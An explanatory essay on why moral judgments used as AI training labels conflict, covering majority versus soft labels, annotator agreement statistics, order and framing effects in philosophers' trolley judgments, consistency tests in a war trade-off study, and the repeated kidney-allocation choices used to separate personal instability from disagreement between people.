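# Inconsistent and Conflicting Moral Judgments, and What a System Trained on Them Should Do

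## How moral judgments become training data, and why they conflict

A computer system can learn to answer moral questions from examples of people answering them. Researchers and companies pay people, called annotators, to read short descriptions of situations and say whether an action is wrong, or which of two actions is better. A training program then adjusts a model until its outputs resemble the annotators' answers.

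Moral judgments used as training data can conflict in two ways. One person may answer the same moral question differently at different times (instability), and different people may answer it differently (disagreement). A system trained on their answers learns from both, usually mixed together, and its designers have to decide what it should do when the judgments conflict. A sensible decision depends on the source of the conflict, which is often missing from the stored data.

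### From an answer to a label

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) collected judgments on 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher has seen a fellow teacher, who is a close friend, bullying students. The teacher must either report it, which might ruin the friendship, or stay silent. Three annotators chose separately, and the dataset stores only the majority's answer, which was to report. An answer selected this way is called a majority label.

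The three researchers needed the labels to test language models. Training data is made the same way, with one more step. Given a dilemma, the model produces a probability *p* that the answer is "report". The training program measures the mismatch between *p* and the stored value *q*, commonly with cross-entropy, −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)], and changes the model to reduce the mismatch. A majority label sets *q* to either 1 or 0, so a dilemma that split two votes to one pushes the model towards certainty exactly as hard as a unanimous one. A soft label instead keeps the full split of answers, so two votes out of three for "report" give *q* = 0.67. The mismatch is then smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the model learns to predict the split.

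If 60 people in 100 say yes, a model that reproduces the majority label perfectly still agrees with only 60 of them. This limit applies to Delphi, a model trained to give the crowd's moral verdict. A small panel can also get the majority wrong. If three annotators are drawn at random from that population, the chance that at least two say yes is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648, so the majority label records the minority's answer about a third of the time. Soft labels from three people are crude too, since they can only take the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

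### What a 60/40 split can hide

Suppose 60% of people in a large survey say "report" when asked about the friend, and 40% say "silent". Perhaps everyone is torn in the same way and says "report" with probability 0.6 each time. If you ask one such person twice, the two answers match 52% of the time (0.36 for "report" twice plus 0.16 for "silent" twice). Or perhaps 60% of people always say "report" and 40% always say "silent", in which case each person's two answers always match.

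A survey that asks each person once cannot distinguish the first population, where all the variation comes from individuals changing their answers, from the second, where it all comes from people disagreeing with each other. In both, two different people give the same answer 52% of the time. Recruiting more annotators does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 60% more precise.

Most real populations presumably lie somewhere in between. If each person has their own probability of saying "report", with an average of 0.6 and a variance *V* across people, the chance that one person's two answers match is 0.52 + 2*V*. That chance runs from 52%, when everyone has the same probability, to 100%, when *V* reaches its maximum of 0.24. If a survey found that people's two answers matched 88% of the time, *V* would be 0.18, three quarters of the way to pure disagreement. This assumes that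 remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second, since people who repeat an answer they remember will look more settled than they are.

Researchers try to weaken people's memory of their earlier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. That is fairly consistent, though the items did not involve moral questions. Other researchers have repeated moral questions, for instance by asking the same people many times which patient should get a kidney.

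A 60/40 split can also arise because annotators fill in a missing fact differently. The dilemma does not specify whether the teacher has already spoken to the friend in private. Perhaps 60% of annotators assume that a private warning has failed, and so choose to report, while 40% assume that nobody has said anything yet, and so hold back. Repeating the question will not reveal this, because each person makes the same assumption every time and gives the same answer, just as people with fixed and opposed views would. Yet these annotators might agree completely about both versions of the story. To find this out, someone has to record their reasons, or supply the missing fact and ask again.

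Such gaps are common. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), annotators usually get very little context, and their unspoken assumptions may be an overlooked source of disagreement. It cites a hate speech study in which information about a writer's probable race or dialect changed people's judgments. Vague instructions also cause disagreement, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists an unclear task as a source separate from an unclear item and the annotator's own attitude. One remedy is to limit what annotators may assume. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, told theirs to assume ordinary circumstances and add no hypothetical facts. This must narrow the range of assumptions, but people can still differ over what is ordinary between two friends at a school.

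### Kappa and the hundred dilemmas

Raw agreement flatters annotators, since two people tossing coins over two options would match half the time. Kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the agreement observed and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, while Fleiss's kappa handles three or more. Fleiss's kappa calculates observed agreement (*P*ₒ) from the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer, and chance agreement (*P*ₑ) from how often the whole group used each answer.

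The annotators in Shafiei and colleagues' project answered several questions about each dilemma. One was which option would be better for the person the dilemma describes (here the bullying friend), leaving ethics aside. Two of the annotators gave the same answer to this question on 98% of the dilemmas. Chance agreement was about 50%, so their kappa was (0.98 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.96. On what ought to happen, the same two agreed on 65% of the dilemmas, and their kappa was 0.30.

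| Question | Raw agreement between pairs | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the described person? | 94–98% | 0.92 |
| What should be done, from the dilemma alone? | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| What should be done, after reading the consequences? | 66–69% | 0.36 |

The number of split votes can be calculated from the pairwise agreement rates. When three people choose between two options, either they are unanimous and all three pairs match, or they split two to one and only one pair matches. The published rates therefore imply that 51 of the 100 dilemmas split two to one when annotators had only the text. About half of the stored verdicts would have changed if one annotator in the majority had voted differently. On the question of who benefits, only six dilemmas split.

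The last row of the table bears on the missing-facts explanation. In the teacher's case, the annotators read that staying silent lets the bullying get worse until a parent complains and the teacher loses the job for negligence, while reporting it gets the colleague held accountable but ends the friendship. Giving annotators the same description of the outcomes barely reduced disagreement, and 48 dilemmas still split. This suggests that they weren't disagreeing mainly because they imagined different outcomes, but the test was weak. The consequences were in the same spreadsheet row as the dilemma, so annotators may have read them before giving their "text alone" answer, and they may well have stuck with that answer afterward. Either would shrink the measured change. The study also had only three annotators, and nobody asked them the same question twice under the same conditions, so some of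 the splits could come from annotators giving unstable answers.

Kappa also depends heavily on which items people judge. Machidon and colleagues collected labels from three annotators for each of 500 moral cases and found a kappa of 0.755 on the verdicts, more than double the figure for the dilemmas. They had picked cases that were short and clear, whereas in a dilemma both options have a drawback, so I would not conclude from the two numbers that one group of annotators was more like-minded than the other.

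The annotators in their study also gave reasons, and they agreed far less on these. For cases of everyday wrongdoing, they ticked the moral principles at stake, such as harm, truthfulness or promise-keeping. The overlap between two annotators (the principles both ticked, divided by the principles either ticked) averaged 0.42. For cases about excuses it was 0.265. Some of this disagreement is harmless, as Machidon and colleagues point out, because a cruel lie is wrong for more than one reason. But it can matter when a model has to handle new cases. In one item, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth "because I stole this car". All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two of them marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay. If the driver said instead that the car was borrowed, anyone who had thought the excuse irrelevant would reject it again, but anyone who had objected to the theft would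 need a new reason to do so. Annotators who agree on one case may therefore disagree on a similar one, and their shared label gives no sign of this.

### Three readings of a conflict

When two annotators give opposite answers, one of them may be mistaken, they may hold different values, or they may be assuming different facts. Philosophers debate similar explanations. Moral realists hold that moral questions have correct answers, and some defend this view by arguing that people who disagree really share the same values, or that they did not form their views by a reliable method. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, a paper in metaethics, rejects both defences. Developers don't have to settle that debate before building a system, but they do have to choose how to respond to conflicting answers, and the right response to one kind of conflict can be wrong for another.

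**Mistakes** should be corrected, and majority voting works best for this kind of conflict. If there is a right answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three annotators is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But majority voting won't correct a misreading that everyone shares, because those errors aren't independent.

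It is hard to tell which labels are mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement, in which an answer reflects a shared view of the item, the annotator's own stable reading of it, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits and momentary distractions. They tested this on 500 items about whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their labels, and two months later the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. An error could then be defined as either a departure from the consensus or an answer that the annotator later rejected. The baseline odds in their models imply error rates of roughly 18% on the first definition and 7% on the second. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from consensus,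 but somewhat lower odds that annotators would reject their own labels. The measure of ambiguity came partly from the labels themselves, so the ninefold figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, annotators stood by many of the labels that a majority vote would have discarded as errors. These items were about language, and errors seem unlikely to be easier to identify in moral questions.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets for chat assistants. They found disagreement in over 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

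If annotators split over the teacher because they imagined **different facts** about the history with the friend, a system should ask whether anyone has spoken to the friend, or answer each case separately. Neither kind of label trains it to do this. The majority label is right for one version of the story and wrong for the other. The soft label is arguably worse, since it trains the model to be 60% confident when everybody would agree once they knew the missing fact.

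**Different values** cause disagreements that neither more annotators nor more detail will resolve, as when one person puts loyalty to a friend above a duty to report and another does not. A soft label at least preserves the minority view, and a model that predicts each annotator separately also preserves who holds which view. Chew and colleagues recommend approaches of this sort where stable differences between people dominate. But the teacher must either report or stay silent, so a system that advises the teacher needs a rule for turning a 60/40 split into one piece of advice. Political philosophers face a version of this problem with laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes the "public reason" view, on which a government may use coercion only on the basis of principles that all citizens could reasonably accept, a much stricter requirement than a majority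 vote among three annotators.

The amount of disagreement over a question does not show what type of conflict it is, and a heavily contested question is not necessarily a matter of values. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns against circular reasoning in which people take the spread of answers as evidence that a task is subjective, and then use its subjectivity to explain the spread. We cannot tell from the votes alone which of the three readings fits the 51 split dilemmas.

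## Do people contradict themselves? Philosophers' trolley cases and a war dilemma

Two annotators may give opposite answers to a dilemma only because one of them had just judged a similar case or read a slightly different wording. Psychologists call it an order effect when a judgment depends on which case a person saw first, and a framing effect when it depends on wording that leaves the facts the same. Annotators usually judge many cases in a row, so whoever designs the task chooses the order as well as the wording, and these choices may determine some of the labels.

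In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed two comparison groups, even though moral philosophers seem the most likely to resist such influences. They work on hypothetical cases for years and often know the research on how wording sways people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that might protect philosophers, and reported the results in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015).

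### Switch, Push and Drop

The later study included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialised in ethics.

The trolley problem is a standard puzzle about killing one person to save several. In the versions used here, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. In Switch, someone flips a switch that diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone uses a lever to drop the victim into its path, without physical contact. Each respondent judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, rating the action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither.

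People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, while people who had just judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2. The text of the case was identical, but the average moved from mildly good to very slightly bad. Ratings of the other cases moved less, and in the opposite direction. Push fell from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, and Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3.

Many respondents seem to have adjusted their rating of Switch to fit the one they had just given. When Switch came first, 24% rated Push and Switch alike, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers compare such pairs to find out which features of an action people care about. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. People who rate Push much worse than Switch appear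 to accept the doctrine, and those who rate them alike appear to reject it, so a researcher could change the size of each group by reversing the order of the cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants whether they endorsed the doctrine itself, and the results were less consistent. In the 2012 study, between 46% and 62% of philosophers endorsed it, depending on the order of the cases. In 2015, order made almost no difference to philosophers' answers (59% against 62%). But non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine more often after seeing Push (60%) than after seeing Drop (50%), even though both cases use a death as a means and so are alike in the only respect relevant to the doctrine. Asking people for their principles instead of their verdicts might not avoid the influence of the examples they have just read.

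### Reflection and expertise

Before the survey began, the researchers asked half of the respondents to give considered answers, weigh arguments on both sides, and imagine other versions of each case or other ways of describing it. These respondents also had to wait 15 seconds after each case before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case and 66 over the second, about twice as long as everyone else. Reflection also changed their answers, since only 39% of them rated the two cases alike, compared with 54% of the control group. But the order effect was not detectably smaller.

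Knowing the material didn't detectably help either. Most of the philosophers (77%) knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the remaining philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are rightly cautious about taking this as a sign that specialising in ethics increases the order effect, since there were only about a hundred specialists and this was one of many comparisons.

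The philosophers were clearly not immune to order effects, but they may have been less susceptible than the headline result suggests. When the researchers compared all the philosophers with all the other academics on whether they rated the trolley cases alike, the philosophers' order effect was somewhat smaller, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The confidence interval is consistent with anything from no difference between the groups to order effects whose odds ratios differ by a factor of almost three.

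### "Saved" and "die"

The second half of the study used a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease threatens 800 people. Some respondents read that Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read the same options in terms of deaths. Under Program A, 600 people will die, and under Program B there is a 1/4 chance that nobody will die and a 3/4 chance that all 800 will. The expected number of deaths is 600 for both programs in both wordings.

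People tend to take the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, researchers have reported framing effects in hundreds of papers. On the first such problem the philosophers met, 79% chose the risky programme under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. Again, neither reflection nor familiarity with framing effects detectably narrowed the gap between the two wordings.

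Each respondent then answered a similar problem about a nuclear accident (or the disease, if the accident had come first) with the opposite wording. The published odds ratios imply that on this second problem the gap between the wordings shrank from more than 40 percentage points to only a few, with nearly 60% choosing the risky programme either way. This is roughly what would happen if half of the respondents repeated their first choice and the other half went by the new wording. Many people apparently noticed that the problems were alike and wanted to treat them alike, but the wording had already influenced the first answer they were matching.

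### What a comparison of groups can show

These results come from comparing different people, since nobody judged the same case in both positions or the same disaster in both wordings. Because the researchers assigned people at random, we can assume that about 79% of the philosophers would have chosen the risky programme if they had all read "die" first, and about 32% if they had all read "saved" first. At least 47% of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently under the other wording.

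The true share could be much higher, because some people might respond to the wording in the opposite direction from most and cancel out others in the totals. Since 79 and 32 add up to 111, at least 11% of philosophers must prefer the gamble under both wordings, so up to 89% could have changed their choice. By the same calculation, the order of Push and Switch determined whether the two cases were rated alike for between 21% and 69% of respondents. These ranges ignore sampling error, which would widen them.

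The comparison can't show which philosophers would have changed their answers with the wording, or how firmly any of them held a view. As with the 60/40 split over the teacher, the totals would look the same whether some philosophers reliably switch with the wording or all of them are torn and the word "die" makes one answer slightly more likely. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by questioning the same people repeatedly, as they have done about kidney allocation.

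People can also show an order effect without contradicting themselves in the answers they give. Suppose one philosopher sees Switch first and rates it 3, then rates Push 5. Those ratings are coherent, and the doctrine of double effect would support them. Another sees Push first and rates it 5, then rates Switch 5 as well, which is also coherent, since both actions kill one person to save five. But the first philosopher might have given the second one's answers if the cases had come in the other order. A developer who checked each person's answers for contradictions would find none.

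### Does "200 saved" mean exactly 200?

People's different choices under the "saved" and "die" wordings show a bias only if both wordings describe the same outcome. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, disputes that they do. In Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, 600 people are at risk, and the safe option saves 200 in one wording and lets 400 die in the other. But in ordinary English, a number often means "at least" that many. If people read the problem this way, more than 200 could survive under the first wording, and more than 400 could die under the second. On that reading, it is sensible to choose the safe option in the first wording and the gamble in the second.

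Mandel tested this by giving people a similar problem and then asking how they had understood the number. Of the respondents, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most", and the framing effect appeared only in the "at least" group. In another condition, he stated both halves of the outcome (200 people will be saved and 400 will not). Only 24% then read the number as "at least", and the framing effect vanished. The first result is weaker than it sounds because people reported their reading after choosing, and someone who had just taken the gamble to avoid 400 deaths might well decide that 400 had seemed like a minimum. The second result is stronger because Mandel changed the text himself. But adding "and 400 will not be saved" also tells people about the losses when they would otherwise have read only about gains, which might be why the framing effect disappeared.

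A more direct test is to insert the word "exactly". When Mandel did so, the gap in the share choosing the safe option fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each group and the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In two recent classes, 63% of his students chose to save exactly 200 people for certain, but only 25% chose to let exactly 400 die for certain. Mandel published a reply, and the dispute over how to interpret the problem continued, but the larger samples make it hard to attribute the whole effect to people reading the numbers as "at least".

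Schwitzgebel and Cushman had two replies of their own. First, experts would presumably know that the problem intends exact numbers, so the wording should have affected them less, but it did not. Second, if the wording conveyed real information, it should have conveyed the same information in both problems, yet the pattern of answers changed. The second reply is stronger, given how far the gap shrank. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that some other interpretation could make the answers rational, but it would not explain the trolley results, where the wording of Switch stayed the same and only the case before it changed.

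If Mandel is right, annotators are again assuming different facts, and a developer can add the missing detail. But if they understand the outcomes to be identical and still answer differently, more detail won't settle which answer to store in the training data.

### A narrower defence of expertise

Some philosophers have argued that we can learn little about professional philosophers' judgment from experiments on the general public, just as laypeople's mistakes in mathematics would not discredit mathematicians. This argument is known as the expertise defence. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested it on a wider range of cases. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each adapted to a different framing effect, and randomly assigned people to a positive or a negative version.

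In one scenario, a man named Carl sees a shark approaching five swimmers. He can lure it away by making a loud noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Respondents rated how much they agreed with a sentence saying that Carl should make the noise, which ended by mentioning either the five people saved or the fisherman killed. The choice of ending significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'. In a scenario modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's problem, the wording affected both groups. Across all five scenarios, framing significantly affected both groups. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference could have been due to chance.

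Schwitzgebel asked Horvath and Wiegmann whether the philosophers' advantage on individual scenarios would hold after correcting for the number of comparisons. Wiegmann replied that it would for the problem based on Tversky and Kahneman's but not for the shark scenario. The advantage on the first problem is somewhat surprising, because in 2015 philosophers had done no better than other academics on nearly the same problem. The comparison groups may explain part of the difference. Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with laypeople, whereas nearly nine in ten of the non-philosophers in the earlier study had PhDs, so highly educated people in general might have the same advantage. Schwitzgebel suggested sampling error or differences in the materials as explanations.

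A reader raised an objection to the shark scenario that resembles Mandel's. Mentioning the fisherman's death might suggest that Carl wants to kill him, and intentions could matter morally. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests this, so anyone who reads it that way has misunderstood the case, and philosophers would still have the advantage of reading it correctly. Even if that is right, the advantage is hard to use because, as Horvath and Wiegmann point out, nobody can predict without an experiment which framing effects philosophers will resist. A developer who hired ethicists as annotators would still have reason to check whether order and wording affect their judgments.

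### A war with more than two ways to end it

A trolley case offers only two options, and a respondent's answers to two such cases reveal little about how they weigh one life against another. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked each person many related questions and allowed compromises.

Country A is certain to win a long war against country B, which started it. A can continue with conventional fighting, which will kill soldiers on both sides. It can bomb B's cities, killing civilians but forcing an early surrender. Or it can do some of each. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A spares all the civilians, and 4 million civilians will die if A saves all the soldiers. Three options fall in between, such as 3 million dead soldiers and 2 million dead civilians. The researchers asked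 people to choose the option that felt morally right.

The 1,745 participants, all adults in the United States, answered 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 of them. Everyone answered each version twice, once under each of two descriptions of the war. In the description that everybody saw, B's civilians opposed the war and both armies were made up of conscripts. In the other description, 845 people read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

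Most participants (71%) compromised at least once by choosing an intermediate option. Those who compromised under a given description chose an intermediate option 58% of the time one was available, so these choices were not occasional misclicks.

Guzmán and colleagues saw this as evidence against an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In his theory, an emotional alarm forbids harming innocent people, while deliberate reasoning favours saving the most lives. Cushman and Greene had suggested that the alarm is non-negotiable, which would seem to rule out killing some of the civilians. Greene responded that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that this misses their main point, that the compromises were consistent with one another. They argued that no version of Greene's theory explains this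 consistency.

The finding matters for training data whichever theory is right. Someone who would choose to kill 2 million civilians and let 3 million soldiers die has to pick an extreme if the question allows only two answers, as six of the 21 versions did. A forced choice can therefore split a group 60/40 even if everyone in it would have preferred the same compromise. The labels would then look like a disagreement between people who refuse to bomb civilians and people who count only total deaths.

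### How to catch a contradiction

Guzmán and colleagues tested whether each person's choices were consistent using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which comes from economics. Choosing option *x* is taken to reveal that the person considers it at least as good as every other option on offer. The test assumes that a person who ranks *x* no lower than *y*, and *y* no lower than *z*, must also rank *x* no lower than *z*, so choices from different questions can be linked into chains. A person violates GARP if a chain of their choices ranks *x* at least as high as *y* but another of their choices ranks *y* strictly above *x*. The test also assumes that an option is strictly better if it saves more people in one group and no fewer in the other.

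Two of the actual versions can be used to construct a violation. Write each option as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions.

- The first version offers (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7). Someone picks (1, 3), so it is at least as good as (0, 7). But (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), since it saves another million soldiers. Therefore (1, 3) is better than (0, 6).
- The second version offers (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6). The same person picks (0, 6), so it is at least as good as (1, 4). But (1, 4) is better than (1, 3). Therefore (0, 6) is better than (1, 3).

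Each choice reverses the other, even though (1, 3) and (0, 6) never appeared in the same question. The choices also look odd given how many soldiers each civilian death saves. The person sacrifices only one million of the two million civilians in the first version, where each death saves 3.5 soldiers, but all three million in the second, where each death saves just 2.

The researchers count a contradiction like this as several violations, one for every option in the loop and one for every pair of those options. This loop contains four options, (1, 3), (0, 7), (0, 6) and (1, 4), which form six pairs, so it counts as 10 violations. Someone answering all 21 questions could make up to 152 violations, and simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61.

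Real participants did far better, with 71% to 78% of them making no violations, depending on the description. The table gives the results for the war that neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted.

| Who answered | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
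| Simulated: answers copied from different participants | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random answer | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The overall figure somewhat overstates people's consistency, because anyone who always spares every civilian or always saves every soldier cannot violate GARP, and about 31% of participants did one or the other under this description. The participants who compromised give a better test. Between 58% and 64% of them made no violations, depending on the description, and they did better than simulated people whose answers were perfectly consistent apart from one random slip.

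For the fourth row of the table, the researchers built simulated people by drawing each answer from the answers participants as a group had given to that question. These simulated people were just as likely as real ones to sacrifice more civilians when each death saved more soldiers, but no individual view connected their answers, and they made a median of 45 violations. A pool of labels can therefore be thoroughly inconsistent even when most of the people who supplied them were consistent. A developer who collects one answer from each of 21 strangers can learn almost nothing from contradictions in the dataset about whether any of those people contradict themselves.

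### Weighing lives, or following a rule?

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind contains a system that scores every conceivable outcome and picks the best one available. They argue that conscious reasoning couldn't have produced the results, because a person would have to track up to 435 relations between options to avoid contradictions deliberately. They also claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP.

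That last claim goes too far. Someone who always spared one million civilians and saved as many soldiers as that allowed would never violate GARP, because their choices fit a ranking in which sparing the first million civilians comes first and saving soldiers second. All 21 versions include such an option, and in 15 of them it is a compromise. This person would not need to remember earlier answers or weigh one life against another. So passing the test shows that a person's answers are consistent, but not how the person reached them.

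This rule does not describe the typical participant, however. Someone who followed it would tend to save a smaller share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and participants as a group did the opposite. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. With a slight simplification (setting a parameter called the elasticity of substitution to 2, close to their estimates of 1.88 to 1.99), the moral score of an outcome with *c* civilians and *s* soldiers alive is

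√(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*),

where *α* is the weight on civilians, between 0 and 1. If each civilian death saves *r* soldiers, the score is highest when the share of soldiers saved is

(1 − *α*) / (1 − *α* + *α*/*r*).

The estimated weight on civilians was 0.61 when nobody had wanted the war, 0.49 when the civilians had supported it, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. If each civilian death saves two soldiers, the formula gives 56%, 68% and 33% as the share of soldiers to save in these three cases. The formula describes an average, and individual participants varied widely.

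Whether people supported a war or volunteered to fight in it is a fact about them that many would consider morally relevant, so these changes of weight are not framing effects. Most participants (78%) gave different answers under their two descriptions, mostly accepting more deaths among people who had been willing, as one would expect. Of those whose answers could have moved the wrong way, 62% had none that did across the 21 questions. A model that compared only the numbers in the questions and each person's answers would misclassify these changes as instability.

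### Consistent answers, movable weights

The philosophers' susceptibility to order and wording is therefore compatible with the consistency of the participants in the war study. GARP tests only whether one ranking of outcomes could have produced all of a person's answers under one description, not whether the person would have kept that ranking if the questions had been presented differently. Of the participants whose answers changed with the description, 49% made no violations under either one. They evidently used one set of weights for the first war and another for the second. They had a good reason to change their weights, but GARP would also find no violations if someone changed them for a bad reason.

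For instance, Guzmán and colleagues presented every option as a number of deaths. Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.61 on civilians when the options are described as deaths, but would put 0.50 on them if the same options were described as survivors. If each civilian death saves two soldiers, this person will save 56% of the soldiers in the deaths wording and 67% in the survivors wording. They could answer all 21 questions in each wording without a violation, so only someone who compared the two sets of answers would find the contradiction. Because the facts are the same in both wordings, this would be a real framing effect, and the war study could not have detected it.

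Many of the philosophers and other academics seem to have matched their second answer to their first. A participant in the war study could similarly have settled on a rough balance in the opening questions, perhaps because of the numbers that happened to come up, and looked very consistent by sticking to it. The researchers shuffled the 21 questions, which spreads any such influence evenly across the group but doesn't remove it from an individual's answers.

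A good fit to one person's answers is therefore not enough for a developer fitting weights to them. The model might reproduce all 21 choices, and predict a twenty-second in the same format, but fail to predict what the same person would say when asked about survivors instead of deaths. It would be better to ask some of the questions again in a different order and wording, and check whether the weights change. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator also helps and takes little effort. A fixed order biases everyone in the same direction, which a majority vote can't correct.

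## Kidney allocation: the same people asked the same question many times

In one survey of how often individuals change their moral judgments, 288 people, nearly all British, judged six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. They rated whether the character should do it, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), and rated the same cases again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second set could be predicted exactly from the first.

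On average across the six dilemmas, 49% of people changed their rating, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The share who crossed it ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma.

Few of these changes look like considered changes of mind. People who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again in a third round a week later, whereas someone persuaded by a good argument would normally stay persuaded. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and they accounted for about a fifth of the crossings.

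The researchers argued that people who give conflicting answers to the same moral question are in effect disagreeing with themselves. At least one of the answers must be wrong. Many philosophers think that when two equally competent people disagree, each should become less confident. Here the same person made both judgments, so neither can be dismissed as coming from the less competent person. The inconsistency is more worrying the more often it happens. Someone who splits evenly between two answers has no obvious reason to trust either. Someone who gives one answer nine times in ten is more like a group with a single dissenter, although the nine answers share that person's blind spots and so count for less than nine independent opinions.

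### Sixty pairs of patients, up to ten times

Developers usually ask people to choose between two actions, whereas trolley cases ask whether to act at all. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) therefore tested stability with a choice a hospital might face. They described two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney.

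Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second of the two studies. To make the repetition harder to notice, the researchers randomly swapped the patients' sides and changed the order of their characteristics. Many people dropped out, so only 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second answered at least half of the questions.

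The researchers measured response stability, which is

(number of times the person made their usual choice) / (number of times they saw the pair).

The usual choice is whichever patient the person picked more often, so the score runs from 0.5 to 1. Someone who picked patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. Even random choices usually score above 0.5. Someone who decided 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 0.59 on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

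| Pair (second study) | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the most evenly contested pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. As a group, participants were almost evenly divided between the two, but most individuals chose one patient clearly more often than the other. On the contested pairs, some participants gave the same answer each time they saw a pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 participants never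 changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Because each person answered repeatedly, these figures can separate instability from disagreement. For the most evenly contested pair, the average stability and its spread across participants imply that two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for answers from two different people. In the terms used for the teacher's dilemma, the variance *V* across people was about 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.25. So roughly three fifths of the variation came from people disagreeing, and two fifths from individuals changing their own answers. For the other two contested pairs, disagreement accounted for slightly more than half.

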